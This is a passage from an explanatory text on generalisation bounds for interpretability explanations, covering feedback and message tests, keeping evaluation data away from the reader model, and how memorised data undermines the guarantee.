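|---|---|---|
| Label of 17.4 nats | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 26 of 144 heads | 0.061 | 0.033 |
| 68 of 32,000 edges | 0.158 | 0.033 |
| 1,600 of 32,000 edges | 0.564 | 0.033 |

Limiting the feedback does not help with a short label, but it turns a vacuous guarantee into a useful one for the largest circuit. A researcher who can finish the whole search on other prompts and test the winner once gets a still smaller margin of 0.012. Being able to consult the evaluation prompts during the search adds the remaining 0.021. A researcher can also calculate both margins in a row and use the smaller, if each bound is assigned half of the failure probability.

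The feedback test requires more discipline from the researcher than the message test does. The researcher may study the evaluation prompts freely in the message test, because only the reader has to be ignorant of them, but must not see them at all in the feedback test. Even a plot of the errors, or a colleague's remark about which prompts are hard, gives the researcher information that the count of answers leaves out.

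### What the reader may know

Before looking at the evaluation sample, the researcher must fix the reader, its instructions and tools, the other material it receives, and the token limit. For the feedback bound, the researcher fixes the numbers of queries and improvements instead of the token limit. Bertran and colleagues note that choosing these numbers after seeing the answers would invalidate the proof. The reader's random choices must also be independent of the sample.

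Instructions alone do not keep a capable agent away from data. Bertran and colleagues removed the validation files, and the program that scores models on them, from the reproducer's workspace. Likewise, the workspace for a reader of explanations must exclude the evaluation inputs and the model's recorded behaviour on them, and the reader must not have web access if either is online.

The guarantee fails if the reader has memorised the evaluation data, whatever the length of the message. Suppose someone has published a table showing on which of 1,000 standard passages a feature fires, and the reader saw the table in training. The message "use the published table" might take four tokens, but only because the reader already knows the sample. The reader then makes no errors on the sample, and the formula for flawless explanations gives a bound of 0.06. The table doesn't cover new passages, so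 the reader has to guess on them, and its true disagreement is 0.5.

Bertran and colleagues offer two reasons to think that memory did not drive their results. The explorers needed many rounds of search to reach their best models, and the reproducers did worse when messages became very short. They accept that these reasons are not conclusive, and recommend using data collected after the language model's training ended. With such data, the model comes close to being Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee.

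How much the reader is allowed to know depends on the age of the evaluation sample. If researchers have compared circuit-finding methods on one public set of prompts for years, a method's good reputation may come from those prompts, so the message has to describe the method instead of just naming it, as it would for batch normalisation. If a script generates new prompts today, the reader can know everything published about the model, including earlier circuits for the same task, and the message can refer to any of it by name.
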